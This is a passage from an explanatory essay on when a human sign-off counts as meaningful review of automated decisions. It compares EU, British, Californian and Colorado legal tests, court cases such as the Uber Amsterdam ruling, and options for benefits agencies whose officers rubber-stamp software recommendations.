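*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* gives a more general reason why software can't replace the assistant secretary. In a parliamentary democracy, authority runs through a chain of civil servants, ministers, parliament and voters. A program can be *answerable* in a limited sense, because people can inspect its records and test its performance. But accountability requires someone who can bear responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. If the chain ends in a program, nobody can trace the decision to such a person. Adding a second AI system to check the first doesn't fix this, because the chain still ends in a program.

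The argument covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. The paper calls these the *Non-Delegable Core*, and its examples include bail, welfare and child protection. The argument doesn't depend on whether people decide better than machines, a question the paper leaves open.

One objection is that the chain already ends in people, because people wrote the rules. Parliament passed the benefits law and a manager chose the fraud score that triggers a suspension, so perhaps they have decided every case in advance. The paper replies that core decisions are those that rules written in advance can't settle. When a program applies a principle to circumstances that nobody foresaw, the people who wrote the rule have not decided that case.

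Sales describes a British case about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The rules counted whatever wages a claimant received within each monthly period, because this made the benefit easier to automate. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two months' wages could count in one period and sharply reduce that month's benefit. The Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational. The government could answer for the rule in court, but it is hard to believe that anyone had looked at a particular claimant and decided she should lose money because her payday fell on a weekend.

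The reply is less convincing where the rules settle the case. A law might suspend any driver's licence at twelve penalty points, with no exceptions. The suspension is coercive, so it seems to belong in the core, but if the points are correct there is nothing left to judge, and Parliament has arguably made the decision already. The paper's position could still be that someone must answer for the suspension, but it would need a reason other than the limits of advance rules. The reply is much stronger for suspected fraud, where someone has to judge what a particular payment meant.

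It may also be hard to identify who is accountable even when people wrote the rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare by assuming that people earned their income evenly over time. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits during the other half, when they earned nothing. Averaging would show them earning A$1,000 every fortnight, as if they had hidden income while on benefits. Sales reports that the government refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, officials had gradually removed human review of the debt notices, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

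Having an officer sign each Robodebt notice without reading it would not have solved this, because the officer would not have chosen the averaging rule or checked whether it was fair to the recipient. The paper says that a reviewer who lacks the capacity or authority to challenge a system provides only the appearance of accountability. It also predicts that the pressure to defer will grow as systems improve, because people will find it harder to second-guess them.

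## Which tests the law applies to human involvement

Many laws impose extra duties on an organisation when a computer makes an important decision about someone. An organisation may escape those duties by adding a human sign-off, so regulators and courts have had to decide how much the human must do for the sign-off to count. The usual term for a sufficient human role is *meaningful human involvement*. The EU, Britain, California and Colorado set different thresholds for it and attach different consequences to meeting them.

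### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and stopping one presumably does too. So whether Article 22 covers the benefits officer's 240 suspensions depends on the word "solely". Read literally, that word excludes them, because a human clicked on every one.

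EU data-protection authorities rejected the literal reading in joint guidelines in 2017, saying that human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. Article 22 therefore still applies when the reviewer only rubber-stamps the scores, as Rijo notes.

An officer at degree 0 or 1 clearly fails this test because they have looked at no data beyond the recommendation. The result at degree 2 is less certain. An officer who checks the £400 transfer against the bank statement has considered the data that the recommendation cites, but may have missed a note elsewhere in the file. If "all the relevant data" is read literally, only an officer at degree 3 clearly passes. A regulator would probably be less strict about a case that depends on a single document.

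A suspension that fails the test can still be lawful. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would most likely need a law that authorises automated suspensions and includes safeguards for claimants. The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so claimants don't have to object first. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so a token sign-off would raise the same question under either version.

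A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made a last-minute sign-off less useful to organisations that want to avoid Article 22. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The company that calculates the score then has to comply with Article 22, even though somebody else makes the final choice. If a supplier calculates the benefits office's fraud scores and the officer nearly always follows them, the score may already be the decision before the officer sees it. The test is harder to apply to an officer who reads every file and agrees with 97% of the recommendations because they are right, since the approval rate alone can't show whether that officer draws strongly on the score.

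In another case (C-203/22), the court held in 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. An organisation that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court. This could help a claimant find out how the software treated the £400. But the claimant may first have to show that the officer's sign-off was token, since the agency will say that a human made the decision.

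Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard their output or stop them. That would give the officer a better chance of reaching degree 2, but it doesn't require anyone to open a particular claimant's file. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so anyone relying on Article 14 needs to check which date applies to the system in question.

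### Uber's reviewers in Cracow

The clearest judicial test of human review comes from a dispute between Uber and several of its drivers. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which cost them a lot of income. It argued that the decisions weren't solely automated, because one or more members of its risk team in Cracow had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud.

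In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the team's reviews were much more than a purely symbolic act (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796), according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The summary's closing statement that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention must be a mistake, because Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also records that the court found the reviews symbolic and rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

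Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side before deactivating them. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

Uber's failure to prove that the reviewers' work made a difference was enough for the court, which didn't need to find that they never opened a file. The ruling weakens the benefits office's position, because the office could produce records of 240 clicks a day but perhaps couldn't name one claimant whom the officer had phoned. The ruling doesn't establish that every reviewer must talk to the person affected. An agency whose officers had no such conversations might still persuade a court with logs of the documents they opened and examples of recommendations they refused after reading those documents.

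The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the decisions, in a form that let them check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. Eurofound reports that in October 2023 the court found Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

Uber later received a far larger penalty in a different case, a fine of €824,990,000 from the Dutch data-protection authority, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended accounts temporarily when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and blocked accounts permanently when the ratings stayed low. The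 authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

Because the authority found these decisions fully automated, the fine gives little indication of how much human review would have been enough. Putting a person somewhere in the process may not help a company, since Uber had people in Cracow in the earlier case and their involvement didn't help it.

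### The gap in British law

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, on 5 February 2026. They allow most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides certain safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

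Article 22C gives people affected by solely automated decisions the right to be told about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Samiul Huq (2026; not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the article provides none of these rights once a human is meaningfully involved, even if an AI system strongly influenced the decision.

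Suppose software suspends Ann's payment with no human involved. In Beth's case, an officer spends ninety seconds on her bank statement, agrees with the software and suspends her payment too. Article 22C lets Ann insist on a human and tell that person her side. It doesn't give Beth the same right if the ninety seconds count as meaningful involvement, though she may still have an ordinary right of appeal under benefits law. Ann's case could go from no human engagement to degree 4, while Beth's stays at degree 2. An agency that improves its officers' work from degree 1 to degree 2 could therefore leave its claimants with fewer rights.

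Samiul Huq argues that an older duty in public law can fill this gap. The duty comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, in northern England. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools, so it had to choose pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

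In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he hadn't informed himself properly.

On Samiul Huq's account, an agency that relies substantially on an AI recommendation must make reasonable inquiries about the system as well as the claimant. The more it depends on the system, the more it should find out. Suppose the fraud software is right in 90% of all cases but in only 55% of those where the money came from a relative. An agency that never tested for this doesn't know that the recommendation about the sister's £400 is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

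However, British courts apply the *Tameside* duty leniently. The 2014 ruling in *Plantagenet Alliance* left the choice of what to investigate mainly to the public body. Under what lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard, a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, even if more inquiries would have been sensible.

Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Samiul Huq discusses, argues that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is sufficient and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate. An agency that relies heavily on a recommendation can't decide rationally without knowing whether the system is reliable, so a court can require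 more inquiries without changing the threshold for intervening.

An advantage of Samiul Huq's approach is that a judge could adopt it without overturning anything. But Craig's worry seems justified. An agency could commission one audit showing that the software is 90% accurate, and a court applying the lenient standard might well accept that as enough, even though the audit didn't cover loans from relatives separately.

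A stricter *Tameside* duty wouldn't give Beth what Ann has either. The duty concerns what the authority knew, so it wouldn't entitle her to learn that software had picked her out or to speak to the officer. It also belongs to public law, so it would be of little use to someone whose bank had refused a loan.

### California and Colorado

Two American states have written more detailed tests, both of which apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes them side by side. California's rules cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, that person must:

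- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A loan officer who reads only the recommendation fails the second requirement. One who checks it against the applicant's file and has the power to refuse it probably passes, so California's threshold is roughly degree 2. The reviewer's available time isn't part of the definition. The rules also wouldn't help the benefits claimant, because they apply only to businesses that meet certain thresholds for revenue or for handling personal data, and they don't cover decisions about public benefits.

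Colorado's test is based on the software's influence rather than the human's involvement. *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Its main duties apply if the output materially influences an important decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

The state's attorney general adopted rules on such influence in November 2026, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. A score, rank or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed "substantial information" other than the output, and had the necessary time, authority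 and expertise. Evidence that the organisation has overruled the software also counts.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager just hires the person at the top of the list. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." The DWP's assurance that a member of staff always makes the final decision wouldn't be enough to rebut the presumption in Colorado.

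An employer that can't rebut the presumption must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role the software played. If the candidate asks for human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days, and AI "may not assist". That brings the second decision close to degree 3. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required the letter to describe any human reviewer's role and give reasons more specific than "internal standards or policies". Such a letter would resemble the candid one the benefits officer might have written, admitting that the software's recommendation was the real reason.

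Business groups objected to the presumption before the attorney general adopted it. In an October draft, the presumption also depended on whether the output was consistent with the outcome. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this condition confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. Crenshaw also argued that the condition gives organisations less reason to have humans review anything.

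The technology trade group CCIA (2026) called Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's. For general-purpose AI tools, it wanted a presumption that the law doesn't apply where a human keeps full authority to decide, even if the human refers to the output. Under that proposal, the law might not apply even if a manager never used that authority.

The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay submitted joint comments urging Colorado to strengthen its rules. An EPIC lawyer also testified at the public hearing in October.

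Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and the organisation has the logs and workload figures. The presumption is also a reasonable guess about how people behave, given how often the professional analysts in the coin-flip experiment adopted the option the AI agent favoured.

The weakest part of the rule is the credit it gives for decisions that go against the software. A company could reject a few recommendations at random and keep the records. Those records would show that its staff can disagree with the software, but not whether they had read the files.

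It isn't clear when Colorado will be able to enforce any of this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's earlier AI law, and a federal court paused enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. The National Law Review says that the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot because it dropped the algorithmic discrimination duties that the lawsuit was mainly about. Even so, Staney reported in December that the pause would last until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, which gives organisations 60 days to fix a violation and gives individuals no new right to sue.

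Colorado's law covers public benefits, unlike California's rules, but the law firm Seyfarth notes that it excludes fraud prevention. The law might therefore cover a suspension for a missed appointment but not one for undeclared income. It also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative processing. A tool like the Home Office's interview summariser could be excluded on that basis, even though leaving one police visit out of a summary can change the result.

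### How the benefits officer would fare

This comparison treats each test as if it applied to the officer, whatever its actual scope. The degrees below are estimates, since none of the laws uses this scale.

| Test | Least engagement likely to pass | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Degree 2 in simple cases, otherwise degree 3 | Reason-giving |
| Amsterdam ruling | No fixed degree, but proof that the review made a difference | Reason-giving, and to some extent being heard |
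| AI Act Article 14 | None in a particular case | Accountability, by giving the signer a fairer chance to notice mistakes |
| UK Article 22A | Probably degree 2 | Reason-giving |
| *Tameside* duty | None fixed for the officer, but the agency must make reasonable inquiries | Accountability, by making the agency learn how reliable its software is |
| California | Degree 2 | Reason-giving |
| Colorado | Close to degree 3, with enough time | Reason-giving and accountability |

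An officer who approves all 240 suspensions at degree 0 or 1 fails the EU, British, Californian and Colorado thresholds. An officer who spends two minutes checking the £400 against a bank statement would pass in California and probably in Britain, and might pass in the EU. It is doubtful that this officer would pass in Colorado, because one bank statement may not be "substantial information" and two minutes may be less than the time reasonably necessary.

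The tests address little of what standing requires. They require a reviewer with authority, which covers the standing that comes from holding an office, but they set the same threshold whether or not the decision condemns someone. Under Article 22, an officer who finds that a claimant committed fraud need not engage with the case any more than a bank employee who turns down a loan, although only the fraud finding calls for an independent judgement of what the person did.

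The law protects mercy even less. An officer could read the whole file, see the note that the claimant's mother had died, suspend the payment anyway because the recommendation was correct, and still pass every threshold in the table. The right to put one's side to a human comes closest to protecting the claim about being understood, but in Britain Article 22C gives it only to people like Ann, whose cases were decided without meaningful human involvement.

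The tests don't protect the signer from unfair blame either. In Colorado, a workload of two minutes a case would make it harder for an agency to prove that its reviews were independent, but the agency could still discipline the officer for failing to read the files.

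## What to do when a sign-off fails the test

Suppose an agency checks its logs and finds that for the past 20 working days its benefits officer approved 200 suspensions a day without reading them. Before redesigning the process, the agency should restart payments to those 4,000 people and have other officers decide each case from the file, without seeing the AI's recommendation. At 12 minutes a file, that takes 800 hours, or ten weeks for two officers each working 40 hours a week.

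The agency then has to prevent the same failure from happening again. It can make the review real, move the human to a different point in the process, or drop the signature and tell people that software decides. These choices restore different grounds for treating its decisions as legitimate.

| Choice | Reason-giving | Accountability | Standing | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make every review real | Yes | Yes, because the officer had a fair chance to notice mistakes | Yes | Only if the officer can be lenient and, in serious cases, hears the claimant |
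| Full review of contested or high-stakes cases | For those cases | For those cases | For those cases | For those cases |
| Human review on request | For people who ask | For people who ask | For people who ask, but late | For people who ask, but late |
| Human authorship and audit of the rules | For the rule, but not for the case | Yes, if a named manager answers for the system | Only if the decision condemns nobody | Only for hardships the rules foresee |
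| Drop the signature and disclose | The letter can be candid, but no person has weighed the reasons | Only if a named manager answers for the system | Only if the decision condemns nobody | No |

### Making the review real

Reading every file takes six officers instead of one. If an officer costs £200 a day, the extra five add a little over £4 a case. The true figure is higher, because officers also need time to think and write. Allowing three more minutes a case raises the daily total from 48 staff hours to 60. If meetings and breaks leave each officer six hours a day for cases, the office needs ten officers. A ten-minute call to every claimant would raise the number of officers to 17.

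The office could instead raise the fraud score that triggers a recommendation until the software produced only 40 cases a day, few enough for one officer to just about read every file. Some people who are hiding income would then keep their payments, but the agency can weigh that loss openly against the cost of more staff. Giving one officer 240 cases avoids that choice and leaves claimants to suffer from mistakes the officer has no time to catch.

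The office also needs to protect the extra time. If a manager hires six officers and later gives them 1,440 cases, each officer will have as little time per case as before the hiring. A cap of 40 cases per officer would prevent this, as long as unfinished cases wait until the next day and the payments continue in the meantime.

Accepting a recommendation should take as much effort as rejecting one, so the benefits office could ask for the same short note either way. The office could also change what the software shows. Green thinks tools that support a decision without recommending a particular answer deserve more research, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests showing a range instead of a single figure. For example, the screen could highlight the £400 transfer and prompt the officer to identify it, without showing the word "suspend".

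Another common proposal is to show the officer the file before the recommendation. This order didn't stop people in the heart-sound experiment from giving up correct answers, and Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely each of three defendants was to be guilty, with help from what the researchers described as an AI system. Its assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last.

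In that last case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But once the first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% ended with the right one. In the other group, 34% did, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Few people adopted the wrong assessment. In the group that judged first, ten of the 74 did, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong advice seems to have made people unsure of what they had read more often than it convinced them.

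So the office also needs a rule for when the officer and the software disagree. For example, an officer who first decides against a suspension could be required to keep that decision unless they can name something in the file that they had missed. This would help keep the decision based on the officer's own reasons, but it would make decisions somewhat less accurate when the software is right. In the two cases where the AI was correct, 63% of the people who saw its assessment first got both right, compared with 35% of those who judged without it.

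Green doubts that better design can fully fix human review. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which may be harder than making the prediction themselves. They also want the software to be consistent and the reviewer to be flexible, without deciding which should take priority when they conflict. Green's example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that, on Green's reading, told judges to use a risk-assessment tool on condition that it didn't change their decisions, which would make using it pointless.

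Green also worries that careful review can make an unjust system harder to criticise. If the agency's policy is to treat every irregular deposit as suspicious, six conscientious officers will apply it more accurately than one hurried officer, but it will still be unfair to people who do casual work.

### Moving the human

An agency that can't review every case could reserve its officers for the cases that need them most. The software could send 240 letters asking about the money instead of recommending 240 suspensions. Suppose 160 claimants settle the matter by confirming the income or sending proof that it was a loan. Officers would then read the other 80 files and phone those claimants. At 22 minutes each, this would take about 29 hours, so the office would need just under four officers. Doing the same for all 240 would require 11 officers.

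This works only if the office phones claimants who don't reply. The claimant whose mother has just died won't answer the letter, and if the software treats her silence as an admission, she loses her payment without anyone looking at her case. The office should also be careful about relying on the software to pick out the difficult cases. A program that mistakes loans for wages may give its highest confidence scores to the cases it gets wrong, so officers should also review a random sample of the cases it rates as easy.

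Human review on request takes even less staff time, but it can only correct a decision afterwards. If 5% of the 240 claimants asked for a review, the office would have 12 cases a day, which would take about four and a half hours of reading and calls. But even if only 12 suspensions a day are wrong, the 12 people who ask for a review may not be the ones wrongly suspended.

Review on request is therefore much better suited to decisions that do little harm before the review. To use it for suspensions, the agency would have to keep paying claimants until the reviewer had decided, and tell them enough to make a request worthwhile. A letter that mentions only "irregularities" fails Ji's test of whether the affected person can question the decision, even if it includes a helpline number.

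People can also get involved earlier, by writing and auditing the rules the software applies. This can't replace judgement in cases the rules don't settle, but it puts responsibility on the people who chose the system. Green proposes a two-stage version of this called *institutional oversight*.

In the first stage, an agency has to justify the software in writing before using it. It asks whether the use is one that no amount of accuracy could make acceptable, as some critics say of predictive policing. If not, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is:

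| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy software** | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy software** | Software decides, or mostly does | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it also needs evidence that they can. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then tests with the staff who will do the job, then monitoring after launch. The agency should assume that human review is ineffective until the evidence shows otherwise. A benefits office whose officer caught nine of 60 planted errors would struggle to provide that evidence.

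In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

Institutional oversight mainly restores accountability. Managers who had signed a public report saying that two minutes a case was enough would find it much harder to blame the officer. But public approval doesn't ensure that anyone has considered a particular claimant's case, and voters who will never claim a benefit may approve a system that treats claimants badly. Agencies also update their software often, so the approval soon goes out of date unless the process is repeated.

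Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports Green's demand for evidence but sees a limit. People can agree that fewer deaths are better, so an agency can test whether human review makes a system safer. They disagree much more about what makes a decision fair, and a report full of measurements may make the answer look more certain than it is. For instance, a test could show that officers catch 90% of mistaken wages without settling whether the agency should suspend anyone over £400.

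Laux's own proposal, *institutionalised distrust*, starts from the idea that democracies earn trust by planning for officials to fail, for example by holding elections and letting courts overrule ministers. He applies six principles of this kind to the people who oversee AI:

- **Justification:** the agency shows that its reviewers are competent, preferably by testing them.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win repeat business.
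- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, in case one has bad motives or poor judgement.
- **Limited competence:** no single institution controls all the oversight.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal, complain or sue when oversight fails.
- **Transparency:** the agency discloses how its oversight works, including whether human involvement is real or only apparent.

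Laux admits that the principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to learn a complicated system. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes, and two people are almost always too few to gain much accuracy from pooling their judgements. Having three officers read each of the 240 files would take 144 hours of work a day, which would require 18 officers. Each might also read less carefully because two others were reading the same file. Auditors can rubber-stamp too, so somebody would have to plant errors for them as well.

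### Dropping the signature

Agencies may resist giving up the signature because it seems harmless even when it is useless. *Strange Loops*, by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, explains why it can do harm. They separate whether a human is really involved in a decision from whether one appears to be, which gives four possibilities. The examples here are from the benefits office.

| | A human has meaningful influence | No human has meaningful influence |
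|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: an officer reads the file and signs the letter | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: an officer signs the letter unread |
| **No human appears to be involved** | *Faux automation*: the letter says a computer decided, but a clerk did | *Full automation*: the letter says a computer decided, and it did |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of a thing, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think a person can be one too. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle-registration office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require paper. The motorist sees a human and assumes that a good argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. They call this a bait-and-switch because the human calms people without giving them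 a real way to appeal.

Unlike that clerk, a nominal signer could refuse, but the effect on the claimant is similar. She may use her one letter to explain her family's finances to an officer she thinks misread her bank statement. If she knew that software had made the decision, she could ask what it had counted as wages and how often it makes that mistake.

The sign-off also misleads the public. People who believe that officers decide each suspension have no reason to debate whether software should. When they learn of mistakes, they are likely to demand better training for officers, which won't fix a program that can't recognise a loan.

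Brennan-Marquez and colleagues decide how to fix a misleading appearance by asking what the ideal arrangement would be. If the decision should be automated, the agency should make the automation visible. If a human should decide, the agency has to give the decision back to a human, which costs money and raises arguments about who that should be and at what stage they should be involved. In a few cases the ideal may be a machine that seems human, such as a care robot whose manner comforts an elderly patient.

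Having a person present a machine's decision may sometimes be acceptable, even when it misleads. Many people think a person should tell a patient that they are dying, even if software made the prognosis. Appearances also affect trust in institutions, which is why American judges must step aside even if they only appear biased. But people can judge whether a deception is worthwhile only if they know about it, and an agency that falsely says its officers decide every case prevents the public from making that judgment.

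A sign-off that fails the test is worse than none when somebody relies on it. The claimant may appeal on the wrong grounds, or a manager may blame the officer who signed. A regulator may accept that a human was meaningfully involved, and in Britain the claimant would then lose her right under Article 22C to put her side to a person. A printed signature on a fishing licence has none of these effects, so it hardly matters whether the agency removes it.

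A defender could reply that a veto officers don't normally use is still valuable in an emergency. Suppose a faulty update makes the software recommend suspending payments to 3,000 people in one morning. Even an officer who never reads the files might notice the number and stop approving the suspensions. Requiring a click to approve each suspension is also safer than providing a button to stop it, because payments then continue if the officer does nothing.

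This is a good reason to keep someone who can stop the system, but they don't have to sign every letter. A manager could release each day's batch after comparing the total with a normal day's, and an automatic limit could hold back any batch more than twice the usual size. The agency could then say truthfully that a manager released the batch and that nobody reviewed the individual cases. The veto also has to work. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the pilots seemed to have the power to override the software but failed to save the planes.

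If the agency drops the signature, the letter should say that software made the decision, identify the £400 transfer, name the manager responsible for the system, and explain how to reach someone who can reverse the decision. This gives the claimant an accurate idea of what she has to challenge, but it doesn't make the automation lawful or supply the standing or empathy that a serious decision may need.

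### What human involvement does to acceptance and accuracy

An agency also has a selfish reason to keep the signature, because people seem to prefer decisions that involve a human. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. Participants used short profiles of American pupils to predict how well each had done in a maths test. They could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the advice unchanged, while others could adjust it.

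In a study by Sele and Chugunova, people who couldn't adjust the model's advice chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model seven percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions, but their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human failed to act as an "emergency brake".

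That conclusion may be a little harsh. The largest errors presumably concerned pupils who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and the participants saw only the same profiles as the model. A benefits officer, by contrast, can open a bank statement and find a fact that the software got wrong. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, also says that the trade-off between acceptance and accuracy will probably depend on the context, including the reviewer's expertise and the software's reliability.

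The experiment measured acceptance among people who use advice, and people whose payments stop because of it may feel differently. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people to imagine being affected by a decision. The participants read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the system's output and used their own judgement to decide.

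Participants rated the civil servant and the AI together as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone and, in an exploratory analysis, as having more integrity. Participants who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to see the process as fairer. However, the average benevolence rating was negative in both cases, at −0.5 with the civil servant and −1.7 without, on a scale from −3 to 3.

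Two earlier studies found no significant difference when the human only supervised the system. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to the civil servant's larger role in their scenario, although their study also measured opinions differently. If they are right about the role, people care what the human does, and an agency can't count on winning them over just by saying a human was involved.

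These findings give an agency little support for a nominal sign-off. The participants approved of a civil servant who evaluates the evidence and decides. If an agency describes its officer that way but the officer signs without reading, claimants are accepting an arrangement that doesn't exist. Similarly, a hospital can't use a patient's consent to an operation by an experienced surgeon to justify having a trainee perform it.

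One way to test such acceptance is to tell people how the review was done and ask again. Suppose 70% of claimants accept suspensions that "an officer has reviewed", but only 30% still do after learning that the officer spent 20 seconds on each. The difference would show how much of the acceptance depended on the false description. Even the remaining 30% would show only that some people see the suspensions as legitimate, because a popular agency can still exceed its powers.

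### Choosing what to do

An agency, or someone judging one, can work through four steps:

1. Ask whether the decision condemns someone or depends on a judgement that no rule settles. If so, a person has to form their own view of the case before the decision takes effect.
2. If not, ask whether a mistake could do serious harm before a reviewer could put it right. If so, a person has to check the file first.
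3. If neither applies, drop the signature where the law allows, say that software decides, and offer human review on request.
4. Where a person is necessary, give them enough time. If the agency can't afford that, it should make fewer of these decisions.

A £70 parking fine based on a photograph of a car on double yellow lines carries little blame. The rule settles most cases, and the driver loses nothing if the council waits for the outcome of a review before collecting the money. So the council can drop the signature, enclose the photograph and say that software issued the fine. A driver who stopped because a passenger was having a seizure still needs a reviewer with the power to cancel the fine. If the council issues 1,000 fines a day and 5% of drivers ask for a review, 12-minute reviews would take ten hours of work a day.

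A person needs to be involved in the benefits suspension from the start. A short pause during an investigation may not be a finding of fraud, but the claimant could fall behind on her rent before anyone corrected a mistake. An officer should therefore check the file before the payment stops, and try to call her if the file contains a sign of trouble or she hasn't replied. Before the agency decides that she committed fraud, an officer has to form an independent view and give her a chance to explain. With only one officer, the agency can suspend at most about 40 people a day, and fewer if the officer makes many calls. The remaining claimants should keep their payments until someone has time to read their files.

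A criminal sentence condemns the defendant and usually depends on judgement, so the court can't drop the signature or wait for the defendant to request a human. The judge should hear the defendant, study the case and write down a provisional sentence with reasons before seeing any recommendation. If the judge wrote down two years and changes it to four after the software recommends four, the judge should explain in the reasons what in the case justifies the extra two years. If the judge has already signed a recommended sentence without reading the file, another judge should resentence the defendant.
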